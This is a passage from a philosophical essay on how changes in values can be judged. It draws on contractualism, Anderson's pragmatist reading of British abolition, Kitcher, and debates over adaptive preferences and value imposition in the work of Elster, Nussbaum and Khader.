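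The reply removes the circularity, but somebody still has to weigh the objections. Karslake thought a husband had a strong reason to want authority in his own home. Scanlon would have to say that this reason is weaker than the wife's, which is already a judgement about what matters in a marriage.

The test also includes a view about whose reasons count. Gerald Gaus holds that a rule is justified only if each person has reason, by their own standards, to prefer it to having no rule on the matter. Scanlon points out that this would let one person block any requirement to help people they consider undeserving. A resident of the town who despised the children could block a requirement to help them. Scanlon asks what has become of respect for the people dismissed in this way, and admits that his preference for taking everyone's reasons into account is itself, broadly speaking, a moral view.

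Habermas hoped to avoid relying on such a view by deriving his principle from the rules of discourse, which he held that anyone who argues seriously has already accepted. Applying the principle to such people would then not impose a standard they hadn't already accepted. Almost none of his readers think the derivation works, and he gradually stopped claiming that it was a logical one. The 1868 debate suggests why it is difficult, since an MP could follow every rule of fair argument with other MPs and never think of wives as people he had to convince. Seyla Benhabib proposed adding universal respect and equal reciprocity as openly moral premises. This seems more honest, though an MP who rejects those premises can then dispute them.

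### One thinker or a public

Philosophers similarly disagree about whether reflective equilibrium is for one thinker or for a public. Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, distinguishes who supplies the judgements and principles from who revises them. For Daniels, DePaul and Scanlon, one person does both. Daniels warns against starting only from judgements that most people share, because this would seek consensus too early and lose possibilities that reflection might have vindicated. Wolff and de-Shalit let the public supply both judgements and principles, and sometimes describe their interviewees as partners in the reasoning. David Miller takes principles from the public, while Baderin takes only judgements about cases.

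Baderin treats the public as a source of evidence about moral truth, not as a body whose consent makes a norm legitimate. On that view, Daniels has a point, because a solitary thinker in the town lacked the testimony of a few particular people, and a poll of everyone else would not have supplied it.

Christopher McMahon argued against Habermas that making a norm's validity depend on a joint verdict creates a further problem. If a norm isn't valid until everyone has agreed to it, nobody has grounds to judge it valid beforehand, so agreement can never begin. And if one person's refusal makes a norm invalid, nobody can criticise that person for breaking it. It seems better for each participant to judge the norm for themselves, but only after hearing from the people it burdens.

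Power affects what people say. A wife who depended on her husband for food might not have spoken freely in front of him. Kellogg quotes one of Kitcher's commentators, who thinks that much moral progress has been "a history of power" and not of conversation. Kitcher can accept this historical claim and reply that his test concerns whether a change was justified, however people won it. But the conversation is then hypothetical, and somebody has to say how it would have gone, as Lopes did on behalf of England's wives. People can be pressured into actual agreement, and an imagined agreement can reflect the prejudices of whoever imagines it. The best available check on both problems is what people say when they are free to speak.

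Kitcher also sets demanding conditions for taking part in his ideal conversation. Lalumera (2025), in *The Experts, the Virtuous and the Wounded*, sees a tension between including everyone and requiring participants to be virtuous. For example, an older resident who refuses to sympathise with the shamed children should be included because he is a stakeholder, but the conversation is not ideal if he takes part.

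### Those who cannot take part

No animal can join a discussion about how people should treat animals. Scanlon offers two responses. One is to restrict his account to what people owe one another and leave cruelty to animals to another part of morality. The other is to require people to justify their principles to trustees who represent the animals. Utilitarians object that hurting a dog is wrong because of what the dog feels, so the trustee is unnecessary. The trustee also cannot settle whether animals matter, since a community that thought they did not would not appoint one.

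Future people are easier to include, because one can ask what someone living near a leaking power plant a century from now would have reason to reject. Kitcher wants their perspectives represented too. But some choices determine who will exist. Derek Parfit imagined a woman, Mary, who can conceive now and have a child with serious ailments, or wait a few months and have a different, healthy child. If she does not wait, her child will have a life worth living and would otherwise never have been born, so it is hard to say on whose behalf anyone could object. Contractualists answer that Mary shows too little respect for her future child, whoever that turns out to be. Parfit preferred to let people now alive object on impartial grounds, which brings contractualism closer to judging rules by their overall results.

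### Ideals that need no one's agreement

Ruth's new priorities hardly affect anyone else's claims. Her firm can find another partner, and her colleagues could not reasonably reject a principle that lets people turn down promotions. Scanlon's test therefore shows that she was free to change, but not whether she improved. Habermas distinguishes moral questions, which concern what is equally in everyone's interest, from ethical questions, which concern what a good life is for a particular person or community. Ruth's question is ethical, so she does not need everyone's agreement, though people who share her values may help her think about it.

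Taylor and others object that Habermas ranks the moral above the ethical without good reason. Several critics also deny that he can separate the two, since people's interests depend partly on what they value. The marriage debate supports the second objection. Karslake saw a home with one head as part of a good life, and the law had to decide whether wives must live by that ideal. Still, the distinction is useful where one person can follow an ideal without imposing it on anyone else.

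It also divides Sam's case in two. Whether it is good for him to value obedience is an ethical question, and the three tests do not settle it. The sect's practice of discouraging questions is a norm that affects all its members, and it directly breaks the rules of discourse. Sam may say he accepts the practice, but if he would say yes to whatever the leader asked, his answer is not the kind Habermas requires, because the leader has in effect given it for him.

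## Learning from experience, protest and criticism

Members of Sam's sect cannot learn much from one another's unhappiness, because the leader discourages anyone from mentioning it. Pragmatists, who judge ideas by what happens when people act on them, would count this among the sect's worst features. Their account of value change is also community-based, but it depends more on how a community arrived at a new norm than on whether everyone could accept it. In *Pragmatism and Moral Progress*, the American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2023) argues that if people changed their norms through learning or discovery, we have reason to believe the result is progress. She thinks we can say this without assuming that the values we already hold are correct.

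### Values tested by living with them

The approach comes from John Dewey, who thought that people need to reflect on their values mainly when their habits stop working. Anderson's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that Dewey distinguished valuing from evaluating. Valuing can be as immediate as a baby turning towards a voice. Evaluating something means asking whether one ought to value it. Dewey treated the answer as a kind of prediction that people would be satisfied with the consequences of acting on the value, which they can test by acting on it. Arguments can show that a value is worth trying, but he thought they could not prove that it is good.

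Critics object that such a test needs a fixed, ultimate end to measure the consequences against. Dewey replied that people revise their ends while they work out the means. Suppose a woman walking to a lake comes to a deep ditch. The only log long enough to cross it is narrow and she has poor balance, so she decides the lake is not worth the risk of serious injury. She relied on her existing concern for her safety, and Dewey accepted that every such judgement takes some values for granted. But she could question that value on another occasion. People can also be wrong about what their problem is, as a doctor may realise when a treatment fails and the diagnosis has to be reconsidered.

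On this view, Ruth's new priorities are a hypothesis about how to live. If she is restless and resentful after two years of free evenings, she has reason to revise them. Sam could say that his experiment has succeeded. Dewey would answer that unquestioning obedience stops people from finding better ways to live, so Sam's contentment is weak evidence. Dewey also wanted people to consider the widest consequences for everyone, and he identified the good with what people of foresight and wide sympathies desire. His method therefore had some moral content from the start, and a sect that taught indifference to outsiders would reject it.

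### Britain's abolition of slavery

Anderson developed her account in lectures on the end of slavery. Parliament banned the British slave trade in 1807, and in 1833 it passed an Act to free more than 800,000 people in the West Indies, the Cape Colony and Mauritius. Almost everyone now considers abolition moral progress. Anderson asks how we can know that people learned something, given that we judge the change by the beliefs that prevailed.

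Anderson's lecture on Britain begins with John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace". According to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, Newton had earlier captained a slave ship, and had raped, tortured and killed enslaved people on his voyages. He was deeply religious and had no scruples about any of it. He looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists had begun to challenge the trade seriously. Anderson explains this by saying that powerful people confuse their own interests with what is right. They can impose rules on people who have little choice but to comply, and they seldom have to answer to those people. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics' *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), an interview that draws mostly on American examples, she says we should expect such rules to be heavily biased in favour of whoever imposed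 them.

Anderson doubts that argument alone could have corrected this bias. Both sides accepted principles such as the Golden Rule but disagreed about how to apply them. American slaveholders wrote volumes claiming that slaves were better off than free workers in the North, whose employers dismissed them when trade was bad. *Slaves and Peasants in the Era of Emancipation* (2020) reports that British slaveholders described the people they owned as a contented peasantry. Even slavery's opponents could reason badly. The French philosopher Condorcet believed that slavery violated people's rights, but he worried about economic collapse and the slaveholders' fortunes, and proposed a transition in which most slaves would have waited decades for freedom. Yet he demanded equal rights for women immediately. Because Condorcet thought that both groups' rights were being violated, Anderson sees a racial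 bias in this difference.

In Anderson's view, contention did weaken the bias. This is her term for the many ways in which people challenge rules that others have imposed on them, which in *The Social Epistemology of Morality* (2013) include argument, litigation, protest and revolution. British abolitionists, for example, organised petitions and boycotted sugar grown by slaves. Anderson says that one or two people disliking slavery shows very little, but hundreds of thousands organising against it is strong evidence that not everyone can accept the arrangement. Contention also disrupts ordinary life, which makes it harder for the powerful to avoid criticism. Moody-Adams similarly argues in *Making Space for Justice* that social movements produce knowledge of what justice is as well as of how to promote it. However, reactionary movements can also have numbers and commitment, so these are not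 enough to show that a change in values is an improvement.

Enslaved people's actions were another kind of evidence, and made it hard to go on describing them as contented. In the United States, a steady stream of them escaped to the North, while there was no similar movement of free workers south into slavery. Others broke tools, walked off the plantation without a pass, or killed and ate their owner's pigs. Anderson reads each of these acts as a declaration that the person did not accept the system. In Jamaica, tens of thousands joined a revolt in December 1831 that began as a refusal to work without wages.

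Emancipation then served as an experiment. In *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014), Anderson compares Haiti, Jamaica and the United States, which all had to work out what free labour would mean in practice. Many white abolitionists had a narrow idea of it. They hoped freed people would become "peasants", by which they did not mean independent smallholders. The freed people disputed the terms, and Anderson finds that in all three places they won more freedom than many white abolitionists would have granted them through moral argument alone. They also partly corrected racist beliefs about what Black people were capable of.

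The result of such an experiment depends on who interprets it. A planter who counted barrels of sugar might have called emancipation in Jamaica a failure, while a family that had left his estate to farm its own plot might have called it a success. Anderson therefore wants everyone affected to help design and interpret the experiment. The British government gave freed people far less say than that. *Damon's Case and the Meaning of British Antislavery* explains that most Britons who supported emancipation thought freed people would have to learn the value of wages, and that the Act prohibited most of the tactics freed people might have used to bargain for better pay.

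### From a corrected bias to a claim of progress

Anderson's inference from this history runs roughly as follows:

1. People with power over others tend to think that rules which benefit them are just.
2. Contention, and experiments in which everyone affected takes part, weaken this tendency.
3. People gave up their belief in slavery because contention and experiments of this kind had weakened the tendency.
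4. So their later belief deserves more confidence than their earlier one.

Anderson compares this to medical research. In a double-blind trial, neither patients nor researchers know who is getting the drug and who a placebo, which prevents wishful thinking from affecting the results. One can know that a blinded trial is more reliable than an unblinded one without knowing whether the drug works. Similarly, none of the premises depends on slavery being unjust. Anderson claims only that beliefs formed this way deserve more confidence, not that they must be true. As with Taylor's error-reducing moves, one trusts the new view because of the step that led to it.

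A slaveholder could reply that the slaves were biased too, since they had even more to gain from abolition than he had to lose. Anderson would say that moral inquiry is about which rules everyone could accept. If so, a slave's refusal to accept slavery is direct evidence, whereas a slaveholder's belief that his slaves are content is a guess by someone with a motive for getting it wrong. But this answer is broadly contractualist and assumes that slaves' acceptance matters. The inference therefore depends on a view about whose acceptance counts, though not on a full theory of justice.

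By insisting that their slaves were happy, many slaveholders conceded that the slaves' happiness mattered, so each escape was evidence against their own defense of slavery. A slaveholder who openly said that what slaves wanted did not matter would have been harder to refute.

### What historians dispute

The third premise is a claim about history, and historians disagree about what ended British slavery. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain turned against slavery when the West Indian colonies became less important to its economy. Later historians have disputed this, but if he was right, Parliament's decision is poor evidence that anyone had corrected a bias. *Heroes and Monsters*, an article in Religion & Liberty, calls abolition perhaps "the most decisive and complete victory in any moral argument" in history. In the 1780s, a view that most people had considered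 eccentric suddenly won a mass following.

Argument probably achieved more in Britain than Anderson's American examples suggest. Most British people owned no slaves, and abolitionists had to persuade them before they would sign a petition or give up sugar. Her claim that argument fails is more convincing when applied to slaveholders. People can also learn without resistance by the victims. For example, many countries have laws against cruelty to cattle and infants, who cannot organise protests, so this one history doesn't show that such resistance is always necessary.

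The historian Christopher Leslie Brown stresses how easily abolition might not have happened. In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, he traces the British movement of the late 1780s to the new political and moral climate that followed the American Revolution. According to 80,000 Hours' summary of his broader case, slaves in many civilisations had periodically rebelled, but there was no lasting and successful moral campaign against slavery before the British one. If abolition had been inevitable, one would expect several such campaigns. Brown's case makes it harder to argue that abolition must have been right because every society was bound to arrive at it. It does not refute Anderson, who also denies that such victories are inevitable, and people can learn something through a lucky accident.

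### Progress as solving problems

Anderson treats a good process as evidence of progress. In a 2012 article, Amanda Roth, who also draws on Dewey, makes the stronger claim that ethical progress consists in resolving problems. This would explain how a society can progress without heading towards any final goal. For Dewey, a solution works if it removes the obstacle or settles the conflict that made people stop and think.

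Philip Kitcher's earlier view, which preceded his democratic contractualism, connects the problems to a function that ethics has served since prehistory. In *Précis of The Ethical Project*, Kitcher (2012) argues that early humans could live together in small groups only because they were capable of psychological altruism, which means adjusting one's wishes to those one perceives in other people. But they often failed to do this, which led to fights. The first rules, probably to share food and not to start violence, were a remedy. Kitcher therefore regards ethics as a social technology whose original function is to remedy failures of altruism, and progress as fulfilling that function, and others that arose later, more fully.

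He compares moral progress to progress in transport. Engineers improve on slow or dangerous vehicles without approaching an ideal one, and each improvement creates new tasks, such as building roads and directing traffic. On this view, moral truth is defined in terms of progress. A moral statement is true if people adopted the corresponding rule in a progressive change and would keep it through an endless series of further progressive changes.

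Kitcher's main example is John Woolman, a Quaker in colonial America whose employer asked him to write a bill of sale for an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote it, felt "afflicted" in his mind, and spent years discussing his unease with other Quakers and with defenders of slavery. Kitcher attributes the progress to the conversation Woolman started, even though it excluded the slaves. He finds no moment of discovery in Woolman's journal like the one when Röntgen noticed a glowing screen and found X-rays.

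This example also shows the weakness of the functional view. As Kitcher acknowledges, Woolman's contemporaries denied that ignoring a slave's wishes was a failure of altruism. Appealing to the function of ethics could not settle the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about whose wishes that function covers. Functions can also conflict. Early rules kept members of a group roughly equal, but ethics later encouraged people to develop their talents, which produces inequality. Kitcher leaves it to deliberation to weigh such gains and losses. On his view, a progressive change may serve some functions less well than before, but not every gain outweighs the losses. He also allows that two traditions could each progress forever without agreeing.

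### When people judge well, and when their concern widens

Buchanan and Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, reject functional accounts because they think some important kinds of moral progress don't serve the functions those accounts describe. They also refuse to measure progress against a fixed list of norms or an ideal society. An ideal society close to ours probably shares its faults, and nobody knows enough about a very different one to be sure it would be good to live in. Buchanan and Powell prefer to improve the conditions under which people judge. They put more trust in judgements about progress when people have good information about a norm's consequences, hear views from outside their own group, know how norms have changed in the past, and guard against predictable biases.

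Inequality is one of the main sources of bias they discuss. Alexis de Tocqueville quotes a letter from an aristocratic woman in France before the Revolution. She writes as a caring grandmother, then casually mentions a tax protest by her neighbours in the village beside the family's estate. The authorities had broken the protest's leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others, which she thought would teach people not to throw stones in their governors' gardens. Inequality can also make false beliefs look true. If a society bars women from all but the most basic education, few women can show the abilities they are said to lack.

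People may be able to judge a reform properly only after it has partly succeeded, because they cannot see what an excluded group can do until then. Reformers therefore cannot prove their case in advance, but they can ask for the reform to be tried.

Buchanan and Powell also argue that people have an evolved tendency to restrict moral concern to their own group when they detect signs of threat from outsiders, such as infectious disease, violence or competition for scarce resources. Where life is secure and people benefit from cooperating with strangers, concern can extend much further. It may shrink again if conditions worsen or if a leader convinces people that outsiders endanger them. This explanation does not show that wider concern is better. A critic could say that comfortable people have merely become careless about real dangers. To answer this, Buchanan and Powell need their broadly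 liberal morality, or evidence that the fear of outsiders was unfounded.

They also value progress that people achieve without great moral harm, and contrast the American Civil War with abolition in the British Empire, which they describe as bloodless. That description leaves out Jamaica, where colonial forces and courts killed hundreds of people after the 1831 uprising.

### Whose problems, and whose biases

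A community can make its problems disappear by silencing whoever complains. The sect, for example, has little open conflict. Sauer's example of the Wannsee Conference shows that officials can also learn from experience how to do something monstrous. Pragmatists can reply that the silenced people still have their problem, and that suppression destroys evidence the community needs in order to learn. This is a good reply where people dissent, but in the town that blames whole families, nobody has to be silenced, because even the thief's son agrees he deserves the blame.

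An experiment may help here, though waiting for a complaint would not. Buchanan and Powell want societies to tolerate "experiments of living" that differ sharply from usual ways of living. A few households in that town might stop blaming relatives for a year. Everyone could then see whether thefts increased and whether the boy still wanted the blame. No resident would have to reject the custom first, but someone would have to be curious enough to try the experiment.

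What counts as a problem also depends on values. To a planter, the problem was enslaved people running away, and better patrols would have solved it. Dewey's advice to revise the description of a problem helps only if people can judge which description is better. A pragmatist could start by treating anything that makes someone seek relief as a problem, whoever that person is. This is a modest moral commitment, and most people already accept it when they want relief themselves. It would require the planter to include the runaways' own reasons in the description. To weigh one person's trouble against another's, however, a community would have to return to something like Scanlon's comparison of burdens.

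Bias is suspiciously easy to find in people who lost. Most people today have nothing to gain from slavery, so they can diagnose Newton's self-deception without giving anything up. If the slaveholders had won, their descendants might now be explaining the abolitionists' biases. The best protection is to settle on the signs of bias first and then look for them on both sides. One can ask whether the people judging stood to gain, whether those affected could answer back, and whether anyone ignored evidence that was easy to obtain.

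The test supports the British winners' conclusion that slavery was wrong, but gives much less support to their views about what they owed the freed people. Parliament paid £20 million in compensation to slave owners and nothing to the people they had owned, whom it also required to work for years as unpaid "apprentices". According to *A New System of Restraint* (Booth, 2023), abolitionists and officials both saw the Haitian Revolution as a bloody catastrophe, and this fear led them to want a carefully controlled transition. Because the test can find fault with the winning side, it does more than endorse whichever views prevailed.

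The test can also recognise many cases of moral decline. After the Civil War, Black men in the American South voted and held office, until white politicians used violence and new laws to take the vote away from most of them. White Southerners then became more confident in white rule just as they stopped having to answer to the people it harmed. On Anderson's account, that is a reason to trust their later beliefs less than the beliefs these replaced. A decline that came about through free discussion among equals would be much harder to detect. Anderson could say that such a process creates only a presumption in favour of its result, which later experience may overturn. If progress is nothing more than solving problems, there might be nothing to object to until a new problem appeared.

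### Back to the town

The shaming in the town faded without an organised protest, so judging the change depends on details that a survey of residents' present values would not reveal. Married residents had made the rule, and the children who suffered under it were too young to challenge them. Both facts are reasons to distrust the old consensus. Suppose a few families began letting their children play with the outcasts, and the broken marriages and bad behaviour their neighbours predicted did not follow. Suppose also that a woman the town had shamed as a child came back to work as its nurse and told her patients what it had been like. In that case the residents learned something. If they instead went quiet because a new employer disliked gossip, they learned nothing, although the children were still better off.

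Buchanan and Powell consider a closely related case, dropping the norm against unmarried women having children. This looks like an improvement, but they think it just possible that keeping the norm would be better all things considered in an unjust society that gives poor single mothers little support. The town's residents could find out whether more children now grow up in poverty. If they do, this would be a reason to support the mothers, and perhaps to reconsider what the town tells young couples about marriage, but it would not show that any child had deserved to eat lunch alone.

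If the older residents who still disapprove keep quiet merely because they are tired of the argument, we can conclude little from their silence. But if they keep quiet because they expect ridicule, the town has started to lose its critics, some of whom may remember what the old rule was meant to prevent.

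## Value imposition and the standards hidden in procedures

Older residents who keep quiet for fear of ridicule could complain that the town now imposes its new values on them, much as it once imposed the old ones on the children. People make this complaint against almost anyone who says that someone else's values have become better or worse. Whether it is fair depends on what counts as imposition and on what the accused person has done.

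### Judging, advising and enforcing

Judging or steering someone by a value imposes it on them if they have no reason of their own to accept it.

A person's own reasons start from something they already value or believe, or from a fact or experience they could come to see as relevant. They can have such a reason without agreeing that they do. A resident who excuses the thief's son has a reason to stop blaming the other children, even if he angrily denies it, so a neighbour who criticises him for that reason is not imposing a value on him. Force can also be used without imposing a value. A thief who would object if someone robbed him has a reason to accept the rule against theft, so the police who arrest him are not holding him to a standard he has no reason to accept.

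On this definition, imposition is not always wrong. A slaveholder who did not care what slaves wanted may have had no reason of his own to free them. Parliament imposed a value on him and was right to do so because of what he was doing to other people.

The definition covers judging, advising and enforcing, which need different justifications. Judging someone's values means concluding that they are better or worse than some alternative, which requires good grounds. Advising means telling the person that conclusion and the grounds for it, while leaving them able to refuse. An adviser also has to understand the person's situation. Enforcing means punishing refusal, through law, violence, ridicule or the loss of a job, or preventing it, as secret manipulation does. Enforcement needs some further justification, such as preventing harm to others.

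A judgement can therefore be correct even though acting on it would be wrong. Vasanti, one of the Indian women in Martha Nussbaum's *Women and Human Development* (2000), spent years with a husband who abused her. She thought the abuse was bad but that women had to put up with it. An outsider who concluded that she should think more of her own safety would have been right. But forcing her to leave before she had any way to support herself might have left her destitute.

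Nussbaum also describes Hamida Khala, a traditional Muslim woman in Pakistan who regretted giving up the veil. When a political lobby asked her to help make veiling compulsory, she vehemently opposed it because she thought men should restrain themselves instead. She judged one way of life to be better but did not want anyone to enforce it. Nussbaum similarly argues that governments should not impose a religion on citizens, even one they believe to be correct, but should make everyone respect other people's freedom of conscience. That is still enforcement, and a believer who wants heretics silenced may have no reason of his own to accept it. Enforcing it against him has to be justified by what he would otherwise do to the heretics.

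### Preferences that adapt to few options

The charge of imposition is hardest to answer when people accept conditions that harm them. Jayamma, another of the women Nussbaum describes, worked at a brick kiln where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. She did not complain, because she thought that was just how things were. Saying she ought to want more seems to impose a value on her, but deferring to her acceptance leaves the unequal pay in place.

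Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) made such cases a standard problem in philosophy. The title comes from the fable of a fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In the title chapter, Elster asks utilitarians why social choices should satisfy people's wants if a lack of options may have shaped those wants. The fox seems to lose nothing if someone keeps the grapes from him, because he thinks they are sour, but he thinks so only because he cannot have them.

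Elster's test is procedural, so it depends on how someone formed a preference and not on what they prefer. A preference is adaptive if someone formed it because they believed that other options were unavailable, through a process that they neither controlled nor noticed. Elster contrasts this with character planning, in which people know that their options are limited and deliberately train themselves to want what they can have. A Buddhist who works at wanting less is planning their character, but, as Richard Holton remarks in a preface to the book, "the fox is no Buddhist". Elster also rules out adaptation when someone wants to do something and is free to do it or not, because necessity cannot then have shaped the want.

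Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, argues that this account doesn't identify what makes adaptive preferences defective. Forming unconsciously isn't enough to make a preference defective, because desires for food and sleep usually form that way too. Elster says adaptive preferences are not autonomous, but his definition is circular, since he defines autonomous desires as those left after removing the ones that formed defectively. Colburn proposes that the defect is covert influence, meaning that the person cannot have the preference while aware of its true explanation. The fox could hardly go on thinking the grapes sour if he realised that he thought so only because they were too high. Covert influence distinguishes the fox from someone who is merely hungry, but the distinction matters only if people ought to decide for themselves what to want, and Sam no longer thinks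 they should.

Nussbaum objects that Elster's test flags harmless adaptations to necessity, such as children giving up the wish to fly like birds, or her own giving up the idea of becoming the world's best opera singer. The test also misses people who never wanted anything better. In a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, 45.6 per cent of widowers called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, although widows tended to be especially deprived of food and health care. The economist Amartya Sen, who often discusses this survey, concludes that people's satisfaction is a poor guide to how they are doing. Lifelong habit could explain the widows' answers even if none of them had given up an earlier wish.

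Nussbaum distinguishes Jayamma from a short man who gives up on professional basketball because people have a right to fair treatment at work but not to a basketball career. She therefore starts from a substantive list of central capabilities, the real opportunities people need whatever else they pursue. They include health, bodily integrity, political liberty and equal rights to property and employment. A habitual preference for going without one of these does not count when a country chooses its basic principles. But the principles secure only the opportunity, so a woman with an equal right to work can still choose to stay at home.

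Desire has a supporting role in this account. Nussbaum talked to malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh who had not thought of their conditions as unhealthy until a government programme reached them. Afterwards they demanded clean water and a health visitor, and they did not want to return to their old way of life. Nussbaum thinks the desire for central capabilities generally runs in one direction, as learning does. Sam would not go back either, and Nussbaum admits that any political system could point to desires it had created. She replies that culture can blunt the desires for food, health, security and the use of reason, but cannot remove them. She also gives weight only to what people want when they are informed and nobody is intimidating them. That condition excludes Sam, but it makes the evidence depend on a view about what counts as intimidation.

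Baber (2017), in *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*, doubts that Jayamma's preferences were deformed. Baber treats a preference as a disposition to choose one thing over another. On this account, the fox preferred the grapes all along, because he would have jumped for them if they had come within reach. Jayamma, too, would have taken a better job. She had no prospect of one, so she sensibly preferred doing her present job calmly to doing it outraged. If so, offering her better options imposes nothing on her.

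This is probably true of many people whom outsiders describe as having adapted, but it may not be true of everyone. Baber is also guessing about Jayamma, since nobody had offered her a better job. And Baber's account contains an idealisation of its own, because the preferences that matter are the ones a person would act on after due deliberation with all the relevant information.

### Khader's case under three accounts

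Serene Khader takes a position between Elster's and Nussbaum's. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, a review of Khader's 2011 book, she calls a preference adaptive if it meets three conditions:

- It is incompatible with basic flourishing.
- The person formed it in conditions that were bad for basic flourishing.
- The person might give it up after examining it and experiencing better conditions.

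Khader deliberately keeps the idea of flourishing vague and minimal. She wants development workers to fill it in by deliberating with the people concerned, because outsiders make typical mistakes. They assume that someone making the best of bad options likes the result, they overlook trade-offs that other people have forced on someone, and they take an unfamiliar way of living well for a failure to live well.

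One of her examples is a woman who risks HIV infection by having unprotected sex with her husband. Insisting on protection would make him angry, and she could lose her income and physical safety. An aid worker might conclude that she does not value her health or cannot stand up for herself.

On Elster's test, the verdict depends on what has happened in her mind, even though the danger to her is the same in every case. If she still wants protection and keeps quiet out of fear, her preferences have not adapted and there is nothing wrong with them. If she has come to believe, without noticing why, that infection is not so serious, her preferences have adapted as the fox's did. But if she has deliberately trained herself not to care, this is character planning, and she passes.

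On Nussbaum's account, the woman's state of mind matters much less. She lacks a real opportunity to protect her health and to be safe from violence, and her country ought to secure both for her. The account is right about the most important thing, but a list of entitlements offers little guidance to an aid worker who has an afternoon to talk to the woman and no power over the law.

Khader thinks the aid worker should ask the woman what she wants. If she wants both health and safety, and her husband is forcing her to trade one for the other, she has no adaptive preference, and a lesson in self-respect would be insulting and useless. She needs money of her own and somewhere safe to go. If she says instead that a wife's health does not matter, the preference may well be adaptive. The aid worker can then discuss it with her and also try to improve her options, since better conditions might change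 her mind even if argument does not.

Khader's approach handles this case best, because it distinguishes what the woman values from what she has to put up with. It is less successful at explaining what is wrong with adaptive preferences. Khader denies that they show a lack of autonomy, partly because treating people as if they lacked it leads to disrespectful policies. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Khader infers what people are like from how they should be treated. It may be insulting to tell someone that her preference is not really her own, but the claim could still be true.

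Khader also admits that some people really do not prefer to flourish, and calls these the difficult cases for her theory. If no scrutiny or improvement in conditions could change such a person's mind, the preference would not count as adaptive on her definition. Outsiders could still judge that it was bad for the person, but they could not appeal to deliberation to support that judgment.

### The argument that no procedure is neutral

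Each of these accounts relies on standards that somebody has to choose. Khader's deliberation needs an idea of flourishing, and Elster's test needs a view about why autonomy matters. Nussbaum argues that the same is true of every procedure worth accepting. Her argument extends to tests of changes in values as follows:

1. A procedure for judging a change must specify what counts as informed, free, coherent or included.
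2. Specifying these things requires value judgements.
3. A procedure that depends on value judgements stipulates values, even if its designers call it neutral.
4. So every procedure stipulates values.

Enoch raises a similar suspicion when he asks why anyone should idealise desires. If the argument works, procedural accounts are substantive accounts with unstated lists of values.

The claim that a procedure must specify such things is hard to dispute. Even a lottery needs a rule about who gets a ticket, and the computer model of reflective equilibrium needed weights before it could be used to judge whether the town had improved.

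The specifications are only partly value judgements. Facts can settle whether a village's water carries disease, and logic can settle whether two beliefs contradict each other, but neither determines which facts are relevant or how much pressure makes a choice unfree. Nussbaum shows this with two philosophers who tried to derive everything from people's own preferences. One of them, John Harsanyi, also an economist, wanted policy to follow people's "true" preferences, the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Deciding whether a wife who fears her husband is in that state requires more than psychology. Harsanyi then excluded sadism, envy and malice even from true preferences, because they were hostile to the moral community that he thought utilitarianism rests on.

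Brandt called his cognitive psychotherapy value-free. He expected it to remove an aversion to marrying someone of another race, because people get this aversion from their culture and not from experience of such marriages. Nussbaum replies that a child without any cultural teaching might also lack an aversion to cruelty or a passion for justice. To keep those values and remove the prejudice, Brandt would have to decide which cultural lessons were good. Brandt also discusses a wealthy man who grew up poor and still eats stale bread to save money. The therapy is supposed to weaken his exaggerated desire to save, but calling it exaggerated requires a view about how much saving is reasonable.

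Still, some of the standards a procedure needs are epistemic, meaning they concern what makes a belief well supported. Preferring good evidence to bad is a kind of value, but people on both sides of a moral dispute usually accept it already. Relying on it is different from assuming that status matters less than friendship.

The argument is too strong, because a procedure can depend on value judgements without stipulating the correct values. A criminal trial depends on many value judgements, such as that convicting the innocent is worse than acquitting the guilty. These affect the verdict, but they do not settle whether a particular defendant stole a car. Similarly, a rule that wives must be heard in a debate about marriage presupposes that their views matter, but it leaves open who should manage a couple's money. Nussbaum thinks that an acceptable procedure "collapses, in effect, into a substantive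 good approach". That seems right about Harsanyi and Brandt, who kept adding or stretching conditions to get the results they wanted. It is less convincing about a procedure whose designers fix the conditions in advance and accept results they dislike.

So the argument shows that no procedure is neutral. It does not show that every procedure presupposes an answer to the question it is meant to settle, or that anyone who uses a procedure imposes values on the people they judge. Imposition depends on whether those people have their own reasons to accept the procedure's standards.

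### Shared standards, self-application and comparison

Many people do have such reasons, because procedures can rely on thin standards, which are more widely shared than any full moral theory. Almost everyone wants to be safe and have enough food. Nussbaum quotes the ancient philosopher Sextus Empiricus, who observed that no argument can convince a hungry person that they are not hungry. A Catholic and an atheist can therefore both object when someone starves a prisoner to change his mind.

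Agreement gets weaker beyond these basic needs. Nussbaum's list includes being able to live in a good relationship with animals and nature. Scandinavian participants in her project insisted on this item, while some South Asian participants thought it a romantic indulgence when people were suffering. She concedes there is no international consensus on it. People may also want something for themselves without wanting it for others. In Rabindranath Tagore's story "Haimanti", a young man loves and respects his wife and sees that his family's cruelty is making her ill. A doctor says she must get away, but the young man's father forbids it. The young man obeys, and his wife dies. Nussbaum holds that his habits are part of him too, so his obedience is not just a distortion of a true, loving self. More information would not have helped him, because he already understood what was happening. Any standard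 for condemning his obedience has to include a claim about what he owed his wife.

Another reply is to apply the procedure to itself. If informed people who can speak freely endorse a rule that judges should be informed and free to speak, the rule at least meets its own standard. This proves little, because bad rules can meet their own standards too. A council of elders might unanimously approve the rule that only elders may judge, and Sam's leader would certainly endorse obedience to the leader, much as Carlsmith's man approves of his own brainwashing.

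A more informative test is to let the people a procedure affects criticise it and see whether their criticism ever changes it. Early versions of Nussbaum's list said little about property, partly because she associated property rights with opponents of redistribution. Women she met in India told her how much owning land in their own names mattered to them, and she gave property a much more prominent place. She designed her discussions with women's groups around equal dignity and freedom from intimidation, both of which are close to items already on her list. The process was therefore partly circular, but it did more than repeat her assumptions, because it gave her an answer she had not wanted.

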